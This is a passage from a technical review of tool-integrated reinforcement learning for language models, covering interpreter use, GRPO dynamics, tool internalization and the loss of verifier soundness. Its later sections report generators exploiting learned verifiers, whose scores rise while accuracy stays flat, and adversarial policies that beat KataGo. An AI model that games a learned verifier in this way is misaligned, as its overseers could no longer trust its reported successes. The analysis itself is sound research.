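The reward doesn't depend on whether the model called the sandbox or whether its code ran. Even so, the share of answers containing code rose to nearly 98%. After 400 training steps the model scored 67.0% on the 2024 AIME, against 40.0% for a version that Feng and colleagues trained for 1,080 steps without a sandbox. The 27-point difference compares two sets of weights, so it isn't a component gap.

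Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, trained base models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights without first showing them worked solutions. The share of answers with code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps. Their 7B model beat a version trained without tools by 14 points on the 2024 AIME, though that is only about four of the 30 problems. Allowing one tool call per attempt doubled the average time for a training step, from 118 to 237 seconds.

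Both teams could have rewarded good tool use directly. Li and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the code failed to run, but this didn't improve accuracy. They suspect the penalty pushes the model towards code too simple to solve the problem.

When Lin and Xu added a bonus for calling the interpreter early, training collapsed because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the mean and standard deviation of its group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, and the bonus changes the reward to 1.1 for the four earliest callers and 0.9 for the other four. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then discourages four correct answers as strongly as it would discourage the wrong answers in a group where half were correct. Lin and Xu fixed this by adding a small, bounded adjustment to the advantage instead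 of the reward. The model's calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but its accuracy on the 2025 AIME didn't change measurably.

### Leaving tool output out of the loss

Feng et al. and Li et al. exclude the sandbox's output from the training loss, and Xu and Wang do the same with the calculator's output in their work on CountDown. One of their puzzles asks the model to make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. The trained model called the calculator with (99 − 11) / (48 − 46), and it returned 44. The loss covers the tokens of the expression and the final answer, which the model wrote, but not the "= 44" that the calculator returned.

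The exclusion follows from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The log-probability of a whole attempt is a sum with two parts:

log P(attempt) = Σ log π(tokens the model wrote) + Σ log P(tool outputs given the calls)

Training adjusts the weights, but the second part doesn't depend on them, because the calculator returns 44 whatever the weights are. The second part therefore has a slope of zero and drops out of the update.

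If a developer left the calculator's output in the training loss, the update would count "= 44" as text the model had written. After a successful attempt, training would make the model more likely to predict 44 after that expression. After a failed attempt, it would make correct calculator outputs less likely, so a model that used the calculator to find 99 − 48 = 51 and then gave a wrong final answer would learn to avoid predicting 51. Li and colleagues add that leaving the output out keeps the model from trying to memorize particular results and makes training more stable.

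This kind of training teaches the model when to call a tool and what to send, but gives it no direct signal about what will come back. Meta, by contrast, trained Code World Model to predict the interpreter's output as ordinary text. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how different calling an interpreter is from predicting its output. A 4-billion-weight reasoning model was fine-tuned only on solutions that used tools, then tested without an interpreter. It still wrote programs, made up their outputs and kept revising, often until it ran out of tokens. Its accuracy on a set of hard competition problems fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its answers hit the length limit. Mixing text-only solutions into the training data brought accuracy back up to 49.0%.

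### An output that no model could guess

Lin and Xu proved two theorems about what a tool adds to a language model. A model can in principle write any finite text, so they count only the texts it writes with probability at least ε, and call this set the model's empirical support. The first theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, a model's empirical support with a tool strictly contains its empirical support without the tool.

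The proof has two halves. The first is that a model with a tool can write anything the text-only model can, by never calling the tool. The second uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever the input is repeated. Suppose a problem requires the oracle's output for a given input. A model with access makes one call. A model without access has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so

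q(solution) = p(solution) · 2⁻ᵐ

where p is the probability with the tool and q the probability without it. For m = 20, the chance of guessing is about one in a million. If the model with the tool writes the solution 30% of the time, the model without it does so about three times in ten million attempts, and an ε of 0.01 separates the two.

The first half depends on the assumption that access to a tool can't hurt a model, because the model can decline to use it. But real models can do worse with access even when they hardly ever use the tool. Cheng and colleagues gave Python to two strong reasoning models, with 4 billion and 30 billion weights. The smaller model averaged 0.07 calls per attempt, and its accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.3%. The larger averaged 0.00 calls, and its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0%.

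The second half relies on the oracle's output having no pattern, which also means a network could internalize the oracle only by storing its outputs one at a time. But an interpreter's output follows from the code, and a network can learn to predict much of it. If a model predicts the output correctly 94% of the time, as Code World Model does on short functions when it reasons first, removing the interpreter multiplies the chance of a correct solution by about 0.94 instead of 2⁻ᵐ. The proof also shows little about a verifier that returns only "yes" or "no", because a model can guess the verdict half the time even if the verdicts are random. Lin and Xu argue for verifiers separately and informally, because a checker can rule out a wrong line of reasoning with very few tokens.

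### Code that is shorter than its run

The second theorem limits the prompt, the model's text, and the tool's inputs and outputs to B tokens in total. Lin and Xu count two solutions as the same strategy if they carry out the same algorithm. A strategy is feasible if the model can write at least one version of it within the limit. They prove that once a problem is large enough relative to the limit, a model with a tool has feasible strategies that the text-only model lacks.

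The proof compares the length of a program with the length of the same checks written out. A Python loop that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens, and so does one that goes up to a billion. Writing out the checks for ten million numbers at ten tokens each takes 100 million tokens. Lin and Xu allowed 16,384 tokens per response in their experiments, enough for about 1,600 numbers.

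This argument is closer to practice than the random oracle, but it has assumptions of its own:

- It concerns strategies, not problems. Adding up the numbers from 1 to ten million in a loop is infeasible in text, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum in one line. The theorem counts the formula as another strategy, so it doesn't show that the text-only model fails.
- It assumes that text has to spell out every step, but a transformer can sometimes skip steps. For the hardest problems the text still outgrows any limit, only later.
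- It assumes a short input. Lin and Xu's example of a system of 1,000 equations has a million coefficients, and the prompt counts towards the limit. Code has an advantage here only if the coefficients follow a short rule or sit in a file.
- It limits tokens but not running time. A program that tries 2¹⁰⁰ cases is short enough to write and will never finish.

Lin and Xu also tested the idea with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, on 512 hard olympiad problems. After reinforcement learning with an interpreter, the model solved 51.3% of them in a single attempt, compared with 35.9% for a text-only model, and 82.0% at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 68.4%. It solved 79 problems that the text-only model never solved, and failed on 9 that the text-only model did solve. The text-only model appears to be the model before training, so the comparison combines the effect of the tool with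 that of training. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without tools tends to lower the 256-attempt score, so the tool probably accounts for most of the gain in that score. The gain was about 9 points even on the problems least suited to computation.

### The rate at which tool use changes

Neither theorem implies that a model will keep using the tool during training. A model can stop calling an interpreter that would help it, because training reinforces whatever succeeds more often at the time. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequence for an idealized kind of training on one question. Each possible attempt has its own probability p, which changes at the rate (R − A)p, where R is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and A is the average success rate.

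Let I be the share of attempts that use the tool, C the success rate of those attempts, and D the success rate of the rest. Adding up the rates of all the tool-using attempts gives I(C − A). Since A = IC + (1 − I)D, the difference C − A equals (1 − I)(C − D), and so

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

The sign of the rate depends only on whether attempts with the tool succeed more often than attempts without it. Suppose half the attempts use the tool, and 60% of these succeed, against 70% of the others. With I = 0.5, C = 0.6 and D = 0.7, the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.025. Tool use starts to fall at a rate of 2.5 percentage points per unit of training time, even though most attempts with the tool succeed.

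In this model, tool use levels off above zero. Training removes wrong attempts both with and without the tool, so C and D both approach 1 and the difference between them vanishes. At the start, 30% of all attempts are correct with the tool and 35% are correct without it, so tool use settles at 0.30/(0.30 + 0.35), or about 46%.

### Three starting points and one training recipe

Hu and colleagues then ran real training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text. The model could use one tool to enlarge part of an image and another to run Python. Neither is a verifier in itself, though a model can use Python to check an answer. They fine-tuned three copies of the model on 2,000 examples each. The tool-using examples contained one call in the Low set, two or three in the Medium set and at least four in the High set. They then trained all three copies with the same 32 steps of GRPO, rewarding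 only the final answer. The table gives percentages on 6,431 test questions, before and after GRPO.

| Fine-tuning set | Questions with a tool call | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy with tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67.7 → 75.0 | 59.3 → 67.7 | 59.7 → 67.7 |
| Medium | 58.5 → 20.8 | 47.4 → 67.7 | 62.1 → 70.6 |
| High | 50.6 → 5.4 | 43.5 → 66.2 | 63.5 → 68.9 |

The three models ended with almost the same accuracy but used tools at very different rates. The direction of the changes in tool use is consistent with the equation. Before GRPO, access to tools lowered the High model's accuracy by 20 points, so answering directly was the better choice and training favoured it. In the Low model, access to tools made almost no difference to accuracy, and tool use rose slightly.

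The size of the collapse doesn't fit as well. If the High model's attempts without a call succeeded 63.5% of the time, its score with the tools removed, then its attempts with a call must have succeeded about 24% of the time to give 43.5% overall. By this rough estimate, tool use should have levelled off near 28%, not 5%. The equation treats each question separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so a preference for answering directly that it learns on some questions probably spreads to the rest.

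The tools were the same in all three runs, so the difference came from how well each model used them. The High examples contained 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in the Low set. Hu and colleagues kept about a sixth of the High examples, choosing those that used tools and had the most reasoning per call, and repeated them to match the original amount of training text. After GRPO, access to tools raised the new model's accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas it had lowered the original High model's by 2.7. A random selection with a similar mix of examples produced more than half of the improvement in accuracy with tools, so longer reasoning explains only part of that improvement.

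When training was extended to 64 steps, the original High model's tool use fell to 0.12% of questions. The model trained on the filtered examples dropped from 58.5% to 2.9% by step 16, then climbed back to 19.1% by step 64. Because of the factor I in the equation, such a recovery becomes harder as tool use gets rarer. At 0.12%, even a tool that raised success by 30 points would increase tool use at a rate of only 0.0004. About three of the 2,560 attempts in a training step would contain a call, which gives GRPO very little to compare.

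### What "permanent" means

An interpreter stays exact however long training lasts, but the model keeps calling it only while attempts with a call succeed at least as often as attempts without one. This condition is weak. The Low model called a tool on 75% of questions, although it scored the same with the tools removed. An answer-only reward doesn't penalize calls, so training did not discourage useless ones. If each tool-using attempt lost a small amount c of reward, the same derivation would give I(1 − I)(C − c − D), and the model would slowly stop calling a tool that made no difference.

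The difference C − D also depends on the problems. On easy ones, the model may learn to succeed without the tool, which weakens its incentive to call it. Cheng and colleagues instead trained on olympiad-level problems, with no reward for calls, reasoning that a model has more use for an interpreter when text alone often fails. Their 30-billion-weight model averaged 81.9% on five competition benchmarks with Python and 72.8% with Python removed, so calls still helped at the end of training.

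Training can also accidentally reduce a model's use of a helpful tool. When Xu and Wang trained their CountDown model with GRPO, reward and tool use both collapsed after about 30 steps, even though the calculator helped. With another algorithm and the same calculator, calls rose from below one per attempt to about one. They attribute the collapse to GRPO's unstable scaling of rewards in small groups.

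Even a model that reliably calls the verifier is a weaker arrangement than LLM-Modulo, where a controller runs the verifier on every plan. In ReTool the model decides whether to run code, and about 2% of its answers contained none. A model that does call may also misread the result. A language model graded Hu and colleagues' transcripts on one mathematics benchmark and judged that the original High model used Python's output correctly in 41.9% of successful calls, compared with 71.3% for the model trained on the filtered examples.

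## Withdrawing the tool: what the model keeps

Developers sometimes have to run a model without the tool it trained with, because the tool is slow, expensive or unavailable. The model's score without the tool doesn't by itself show how much the model gained from training with it, because reinforcement learning on the same problems without the tool would also have improved the model.

### Separating the tool's share of the improvement

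Ma and colleagues address this with a framework called MED, short for Measure–Explain–Diagnose. They save copies of a model at regular intervals during training and test every copy with and without the tool. For each copy,

change with the tool = change without the tool + change in the component gap

where each change is relative to the start of training. In the earlier example of the puzzle checker, this is 0.05 = 0.30 − 0.25. To find the tool's share, they add up the size of each right-hand term over the whole of training, ignoring signs, and divide the total for the component gap by the sum of the two totals.

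MED was applied to two vision-language models, both trained with GRPO on about 15,000 questions and able to crop and enlarge parts of the image. The tool accounted for 30% of the change in Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with this tool, and 22% in Qwen3-VL, which did. The rest of the change also appeared without the tool.

Because the share ignores signs, it can be large even when the tool is becoming less useful. If both terms in the puzzle example had changed at a constant rate, the tool's share would have been 0.25/0.55, or 45%, even though the checker was contributing less and less. Similarly, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it.

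The later steps of MED examine where the gap comes from. Over training, both models made fewer tool-related errors on questions they could solve without the tool. But the number of questions they could answer only with a crop levelled off for Qwen2.5-VL and fell for Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues inspected 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after cropping. The model had enlarged the wrong region in 52 of them and the right region in 37.

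Training with the tool raised Qwen2.5-VL's tool-free accuracy from 48.4% to 63.6%, but a control run with the same training and no tool reached 64.4%. For Qwen3-VL, the final tool-free accuracies were 68.1% after training with the tool and 67.8% after training without it. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the weights absorbed anything from the tool.

### What ordinary tool training leaves behind

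Even if the averages are equal, training with the tool could have helped on particular questions. Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training question by question in *Tool-to-Self*. They trained copies of one fine-tuned model on the same data, either with GRPO and image tools or with GRPO alone, and ran each method four times. The component gap of the tool-trained copies peaked at 6.4 points around step 125 and then shrank to 3.6.

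They then looked at repairable questions, which the original model got wrong on its own but right once it saw the correct tool output. Their internalization rate is the share of these questions that the tool-trained copy solves and the other copy fails, with neither using tools. This excludes the improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning.

The rate depended on whether the model's input still contained the detail needed to answer the question. Image models shrink large pictures before processing them. If a photo 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 1,000, a street sign 40 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide, perhaps too small to read, while a tool that works on the original can still read it. Cui and colleagues reran each tool on the shrunken image, enlarged back to its original size. If the output still led the model to the right answer, they called the question computation-bound. If not,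 they called it information-bound.

On computation-bound questions, the internalization rate peaked at about 19% near step 163 and fell to 14% by the end of training. On information-bound questions it stayed at about 2%, which the paper treats as noise. Supplying the images for these questions at higher resolution raised the rate almost to the computation-bound level, so the obstacle was the input rather than the type of question. The paper attributes the decline on computation-bound questions to the reward, which depends on the final answer and does not encourage the model to retain what it has internalized.

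The 19% may be somewhat too high. Two separately trained models will differ on some questions by chance, and more often on questions within their reach than on questions where both lack the information. The 2% rate may therefore understate the noise among computation-bound questions. Comparing two copies that both trained without tools would show how much of the 19% is due to chance.

Cui and colleagues' distinction may also explain why Ma and colleagues saw no benefit in their control run. Their benchmarks mostly test small details in large images, where zooming often supplies information missing from the model's input.

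### Computing tools and information tools

The distinction extends beyond images. A computing tool works out something that already follows from the model's input and weights, while an information tool adds something that doesn't follow from them. Training can in principle teach a network to do a computing tool's work, but it can't teach the network to recover information it never received. The same program can be either kind of tool, depending on the problem and the input.

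The value of 347 × 28 follows from the expression, so how well a network can replace a calculator depends only on the network's accuracy and the length of its working.

A proof checker is mostly a computing tool too, since its verdict follows from the theorem, the proof and the rules of the logic. But if a proof cites a library lemma the model has never seen, the checker also supplies information, because it has the lemma's exact statement. Adding that statement to the prompt makes the check pure computation again, much as a sharper image did for Cui and colleagues.

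Web search mainly provides information. Training can store facts that don't change, and searching for a fact the model has already learned returns nothing new. But weights fixed last month can't contain yesterday's football result, and facts stored in them can go out of date.

A laboratory measurement gets its information from the world. Nobody knows the melting point of a newly made compound until someone measures it. A network trained on thousands of past measurements may predict the value well, but checking the prediction still requires the measurement.

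Exact verifiers such as plan validators and test suites mostly compute results rather than supply new information, provided that the model has the domain description or the test cases. The obstacles to internalizing them are then long runs and small errors, as in the simulated interpreter, not missing information.

### Withdrawing the tool on a schedule

Cui and colleagues designed their training method, Tool-to-Self, to make internalization deliberate. It uses three image tools: one reads text, one turns charts into tables, and one locates objects and crops the image around them. Training has four steps:

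1. The researchers collect repairable questions and keep those whose decisive details the model can see, raising the image resolution where this helps.
2. The model fine-tunes on about 10,000 worked examples that a much larger model has written up from the repaired attempts. The loss includes the tools' outputs, so the model learns to predict what each tool will return.
3. Reinforcement learning starts with the training program running every tool call. The chance that it runs a call then falls steadily from 100% to zero over the first 500 of 600 steps. When the program withholds a call, the model writes the output it expects and continues from that.
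4. The real tool still runs out of the model's sight, and the program compares its output with the model's prediction.

Halfway through the withdrawal, each call has a 50% chance of running. An attempt with two calls then gets one real output half the time, two a quarter of the time, and none a quarter of the time.

Unlike ReTool and ToRL, Tool-to-Self trains directly on the tools' output, first in the fine-tuning and then through the reward:

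R = R_ans + 0.5 · R_obs

R_ans is the reward for a correct answer. R_obs is the average similarity between the predicted and real outputs of the withheld calls. If the program withholds two calls and the predictions score 0.9 and 0.6, R_obs is 0.75, and a correct answer earns a total reward of 1.375. A wrong answer with perfect predictions earns only 0.5, so the answer still counts for more than the predictions.

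An attempt with no withheld calls has R_obs = 0. This slightly rewards the model for continuing to request tools, which may be one reason it still wrote requests after the tools were withdrawn. Cui and colleagues think the requests help the model specify which detail to look for.

A third training signal covers what the model does with a tool's output. Training moves the tool-free model's next-token probabilities towards those of a copy that sees the real outputs, but only when the copy answers correctly. Wu and Raghunathan's verifier learned in the same way from a copy that could see the reference solution.

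### Results without the tools

The final 7-billion-parameter model averaged 74.3 on 11 image benchmarks without using tools. A model trained from the same fine-tuned starting point with GRPO alone averaged 70.8. Cui and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The internalization rates in the table are for computation-bound questions at step 600.

| Version | Average score | Internalization rate | Similarity of predicted outputs |
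|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.3 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| No output prediction in fine-tuning | 71.5 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| No reward for predicted outputs | 73.0 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| No learning from the better-informed copy | 73.6 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Tools removed all at once at step 250 | 72.5 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Penalty for each call instead of a schedule | 71.9 | 0.13 | not given |

With the tool withdrawn, the full method's rate was 42%, three times the 14% after ordinary tool training. Learning to predict outputs before reinforcement learning contributed the most. Withdrawing the tool gradually worked better than withdrawing it suddenly, and penalizing tool calls worked no better than ordinary tool training. A penalty teaches the model to stop calling the tool, but doesn't by itself teach it to do the tool's work.

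Accuracy kept rising after step 500, when the model no longer received any real tool outputs. Removing the tools and the instructions about them from the final model lowered its average score by less than 1.6%, or about one point. The gap may be small partly because the model got worse at using real outputs after it stopped receiving them.

The model also stayed ahead of its base model at up to 256 attempts per question on three benchmarks. In Yue and colleagues' tests, models trained only on verdicts lost that lead, while a distilled model kept it. Tool-to-Self resembles distillation because a tool's output gives a target for many tokens, and distillation could explain much of its gain. A model that learned from the same examples and tools by distillation alone averaged 73.0. It gained 2.2 points over plain GRPO, compared with 3.5 for Tool-to-Self, and did slightly better on the reasoning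 benchmarks.

The best tool-using models still outperformed Tool-to-Self on OCRBench, which tests text reading, and V*, which tests the search for small details. The highest score among five tool-using models was 88.2 on each benchmark, while Tool-to-Self scored 81.2 on OCRBench and 85.2 on V*. Cui and colleagues suggest that tools supply information on these tasks that the model can't get from its own input.

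### Removing search and code

Most of this evidence concerns images, but a few removal tests cover web-style search, code and mathematics. In *AutoTIR*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose between a search engine and a Python interpreter, then told the trained model not to use either.

| Benchmark | Untrained model | Trained, with tools | Trained, tools forbidden |
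|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | 19.3 | 43.2 | 22.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (factual questions) | 25.5 | 44.5 | 25.4 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 20.4 | 62.6 | 56.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.6 | 88.5 | 83.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.7 | 51.0 | 34.0 |

On factual questions, forbidding the tools erased nearly all of the improvement. Wei and colleagues excluded search results from the training loss, so the model was not directly trained to memorize them, and it could not work out the missing facts by reasoning. In mathematics, the trained model kept most of its score without the tools, losing 5 to 6 points. These results match the difference between tools that supply information and tools that compute.

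In the table, the score for following instructions also fell by 17 points, although those tasks seldom require a search or a program. The wording that forbids tools may itself hurt performance, as blocking a described tool did in Ma and colleagues' tests. The untrained model's score of 18.6 on GSM8K is also far below the 91.6 that another team measured for the same model without tools, so much of the apparent gain in mathematics may come from learning the answer format that Wei and colleagues' scoring required.

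The 91.6 comes from *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026), which found that removing the tools changed almost nothing. Its method credits each part of an attempt separately. An added estimator predicts the chance of success at every boundary between parts, such as before and after a search, and each part's advantage is the change in that prediction. Suppose the chance starts at 0.3, a good search raises it to 0.6, a summary that omits the key fact lowers it to 0.4, and a wrong final answer lowers it to 0. The advantages are +0.3, −0.2 and −0.4. GRPO would give all three parts the same advantage.

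After this training, the 7-billion-weight model scored 91.4 on GSM8K without tools, against 91.6 before. The 3-billion-weight model scored 85.6, against 85.3. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their training doesn't make a model dependent on tools. The scores don't show internalization either, but GSM8K leaves little room for improvement. Before this training, the 7B model failed only 3% of the questions in all five unaided attempts, and after it, the model scored 91.5 with tools.

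The trained 7B model was also forced to search on 200 factual questions it could answer from memory, with the results either left intact or tampered with. It scored 85.5 with a working search and 83.0 with an empty result, but fell further with an irrelevant passage (79.5) or garbled text (78.0).

Cheng and colleagues found a larger gap on harder mathematics when they removed Python, and their smaller model began to invent program outputs. Tool-to-Self deliberately trains its model to write its own tool outputs, but rewards it for getting them right.

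Code World Model is the nearest equivalent for code. Its training on recorded program runs resembles the second step of Tool-to-Self, but without gradually withdrawing the tool. An interpreter would suit the rest of the Tool-to-Self method well, because a program can compare predicted and real outputs exactly, whereas image tools need a similarity measure.

### Learning only the tool's description

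Some work described as tool internalization moves a tool's documentation into the weights, while the tool still runs externally and returns its results. *TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of several thousand tools its own token and trained the model to produce the token from the tool's documentation and the documentation from the token. The model then chose tools and filled in their parameters without documentation in the prompt. On tools from a separate dataset, it got 26.0% of calls exactly right, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier method.

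Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, used fine-tuning to replace the prompt's descriptions of a fixed catalogue of 23 industrial tools. They trained a small set of added weights on about 1,700 examples, which cut the prompt from roughly 2,400 tokens to 128. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.65 on F1, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary tools. The original model scored 0.47 with the full catalogue in its prompt and zero without it. The original model had not been fine-tuned on example plans, so the comparison doesn't show that weights store descriptions better than a prompt does.

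A tool's description is short and fixed, so a network can memorize it. The description lists the arguments the tool takes but doesn't contain the tool's answers, so a model that has memorized a calculator's manual still has to send 347 × 28 to the calculator. If engineers add a tool, the model needs more training or a longer prompt that describes it.

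## Soundness after an exact checker is replaced by a learned one

If a developer switches off the exact verifier once a network judges answers well, the system loses soundness, the property that a verifier never accepts a wrong proposal. The resulting harm depends less on the network's average accuracy than on which proposals it receives.

### What average accuracy hides

Suppose 5% of a generator's proposals are correct, and a learned verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, the verifier accepts 475 of the 500 correct ones and 190 of the 9,500 wrong ones. It judges 97.9% of all proposals correctly, but only 71% of the 665 it accepts are correct.

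If p is the share of correct proposals, a the acceptance rate for correct ones and b the acceptance rate for wrong ones, then

share of accepted proposals that are correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With a = 95% and b = 2%, this gives:

| Correct proposals | Verifier's accuracy | Accepted proposals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 71.4% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 32.4% |
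| 0.1% | 98.0% | 4.5% |

Further down the table, the verifier's accuracy rises slightly, but its acceptances become nearly worthless. A sound verifier has b = 0, so every proposal it accepts is correct for any p.

Retrying makes a false acceptance more likely. A loop like LLM-Modulo stops at the first proposal that the verifier accepts. If the generator can't solve the problem at all, any acceptance is false. With a verifier that accepts 2% of wrong proposals, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a verifier that accepts only about one wrong proposal in 10,000. An exact verifier would reject all 100, and the system would report failure.

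In practice, a verifier's errors on repeated tries at the same problem aren't independent. In the extreme case, the verifier accepts every wrong proposal on 2% of problems and none on the others, so the chance of a false acceptance stays at 2% however often the generator tries. But correlated errors also make repeated checking less effective. If two verifiers each accepted 2% of wrong proposals and erred independently, both would accept a wrong proposal only 0.04% of the time, whereas two related models may miss the same flaw. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a mathematician's manuscript whose proof OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro had drafted and then repaired. Three further reviews by OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify, a separate AI refereeing system, then found an error that broke the proof.

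### Selection against a learned verifier

The 2% in these examples is an average over the proposals the generator wrote when the verifier was tested. Selecting proposals by the verifier's approval changes the mix, so the 2% no longer applies. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 wrong proofs, and the verifier gives low scores to 980 of them. A program that picks the highest-scoring proof will always pick one of the 20 that the verifier misjudged.

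Training selects more strongly, because it also makes the misjudged attempts more common. In the idealized training equation of Hu and colleagues, an attempt's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose that no attempt at a problem is correct, but 1% contain a flaw that the verifier misses. The share E of these attempts grows at the rate E(1 − E), reaching 50% after 4.6 units of training time and 99% after 9.2. By then the verifier accepts 99% of the wrong attempts it receives instead of 1%, although its weights haven't changed.

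Training a generator against a sound verifier favours correct proposals because only they earn a reward. With an untrained verifier, Wu and Raghunathan instead saw the verifier's scores keep rising while the generator's accuracy stayed flat. A generator in this position can query a fixed target any number of times, which is the access an attacker would want. Researchers have used that kind of access to beat Go programs.

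### Beating superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo relies on a network to judge unfinished positions during its search.

An adversary network trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own moves. As its win rate rose, it faced stronger versions of KataGo.

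The first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games, after using 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that kept KataGo from passing until passing couldn't change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

A second adversary, trained against the version with the rule, found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The table shows this adversary's results against KataGo without the extra rule. A visit is one step of KataGo's search.

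| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs.

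KataGo's value network typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The search follows the rules exactly but uses the same network to evaluate unfinished positions, so the rules can correct the error only once the search reaches the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot under standard conditions. He also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

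### Defenses and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a later KataGo network that used only 32 visits. After more training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each.

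| Defense | New adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% | 65,536 |
| A vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

The third defense tested whether convolutional networks fail to recognise large rings because they build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. It used a transformer, which relates distant points directly, but the transformer had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions.

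The defenses did make attacks harder. Against the defender from the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defender lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained on, but it failed against variations in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program, but in their experiments, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

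A similar pattern appeared in a neural decoder, a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attacking agent succeeded in 91.2% of its attempts to fool a decoder that was about 96% accurate. Retraining the decoder cut the attack's success rate to 16.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points. A newly trained agent then found another weak point.

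### Learned distances in path-finding

A path-finding search can lose its guarantee of optimal solutions without any attacker. The standard algorithm, A*, gives each place n the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the cost of the best known route from the start to n, and h is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. The search always extends the place with the lowest score, and it finishes when the goal itself has the lowest score. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the route it returns is a cheapest one. Until the search completes an optimal route of cost C, some place on that route is waiting with a score of at most C, and the search will extend that place before it returns anything more expensive.

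Suppose two routes lead from a depot to a shop. The route through A costs 2 + 2 = 4, and the route through B costs 1 + 4 = 5. With exact estimates of the remaining cost, A scores 4 and B scores 5, so the search extends A and returns the cheaper route. If a network estimates A's remaining cost as 5 instead of 2, A scores 7. The search then extends B, reaches the shop at a cost of 5, and stops.

A network that learns to minimize its average error will overestimate some distances, and a single overestimate on the shortest route can make the search miss it. The returned route is still valid because every step comes from the real map. If a designer can prove that the network's estimate h is never more than w times the true remaining distance, the returned route is at most w times as long as the shortest one, but a trained network normally comes without such a proof.

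The guarantee returns if the network determines only the order of the search and a provable lower bound determines when to stop. Suppose the straight-line distance from A to the shop is 1, so the trip between them must have a length of at least 1. After finding the route of length 5, the search still has an unexplored route through A that could be as short as 2 + 1 = 3. It therefore continues, finds the route of length 4, and stops once no remaining route could be shorter. The network's errors can now slow the search but don't affect the answer.

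### Checking the final output exactly

Theorem provers that train against Lean divide the work in the same way. The network proposes proof steps, a learned value estimate may guide the search, and Lean checks the complete proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combined a language model with AlphaZero's training loop and used Lean as its environment. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into Lean.

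AlphaProof's value estimate can be as wrong as KataGo's, but a misjudged line of proof only wastes search, because a prover can wait for Lean to check the proof before releasing it. KataGo has to play its move before the rules determine who wins, so a misjudgment can lose it the game.

More recent provers can prove some research theorems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains Lean statements of 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal. By October 2, 2026, Axiom Prover had supplied accepted proofs for 40 of them, and the next best system for 34.

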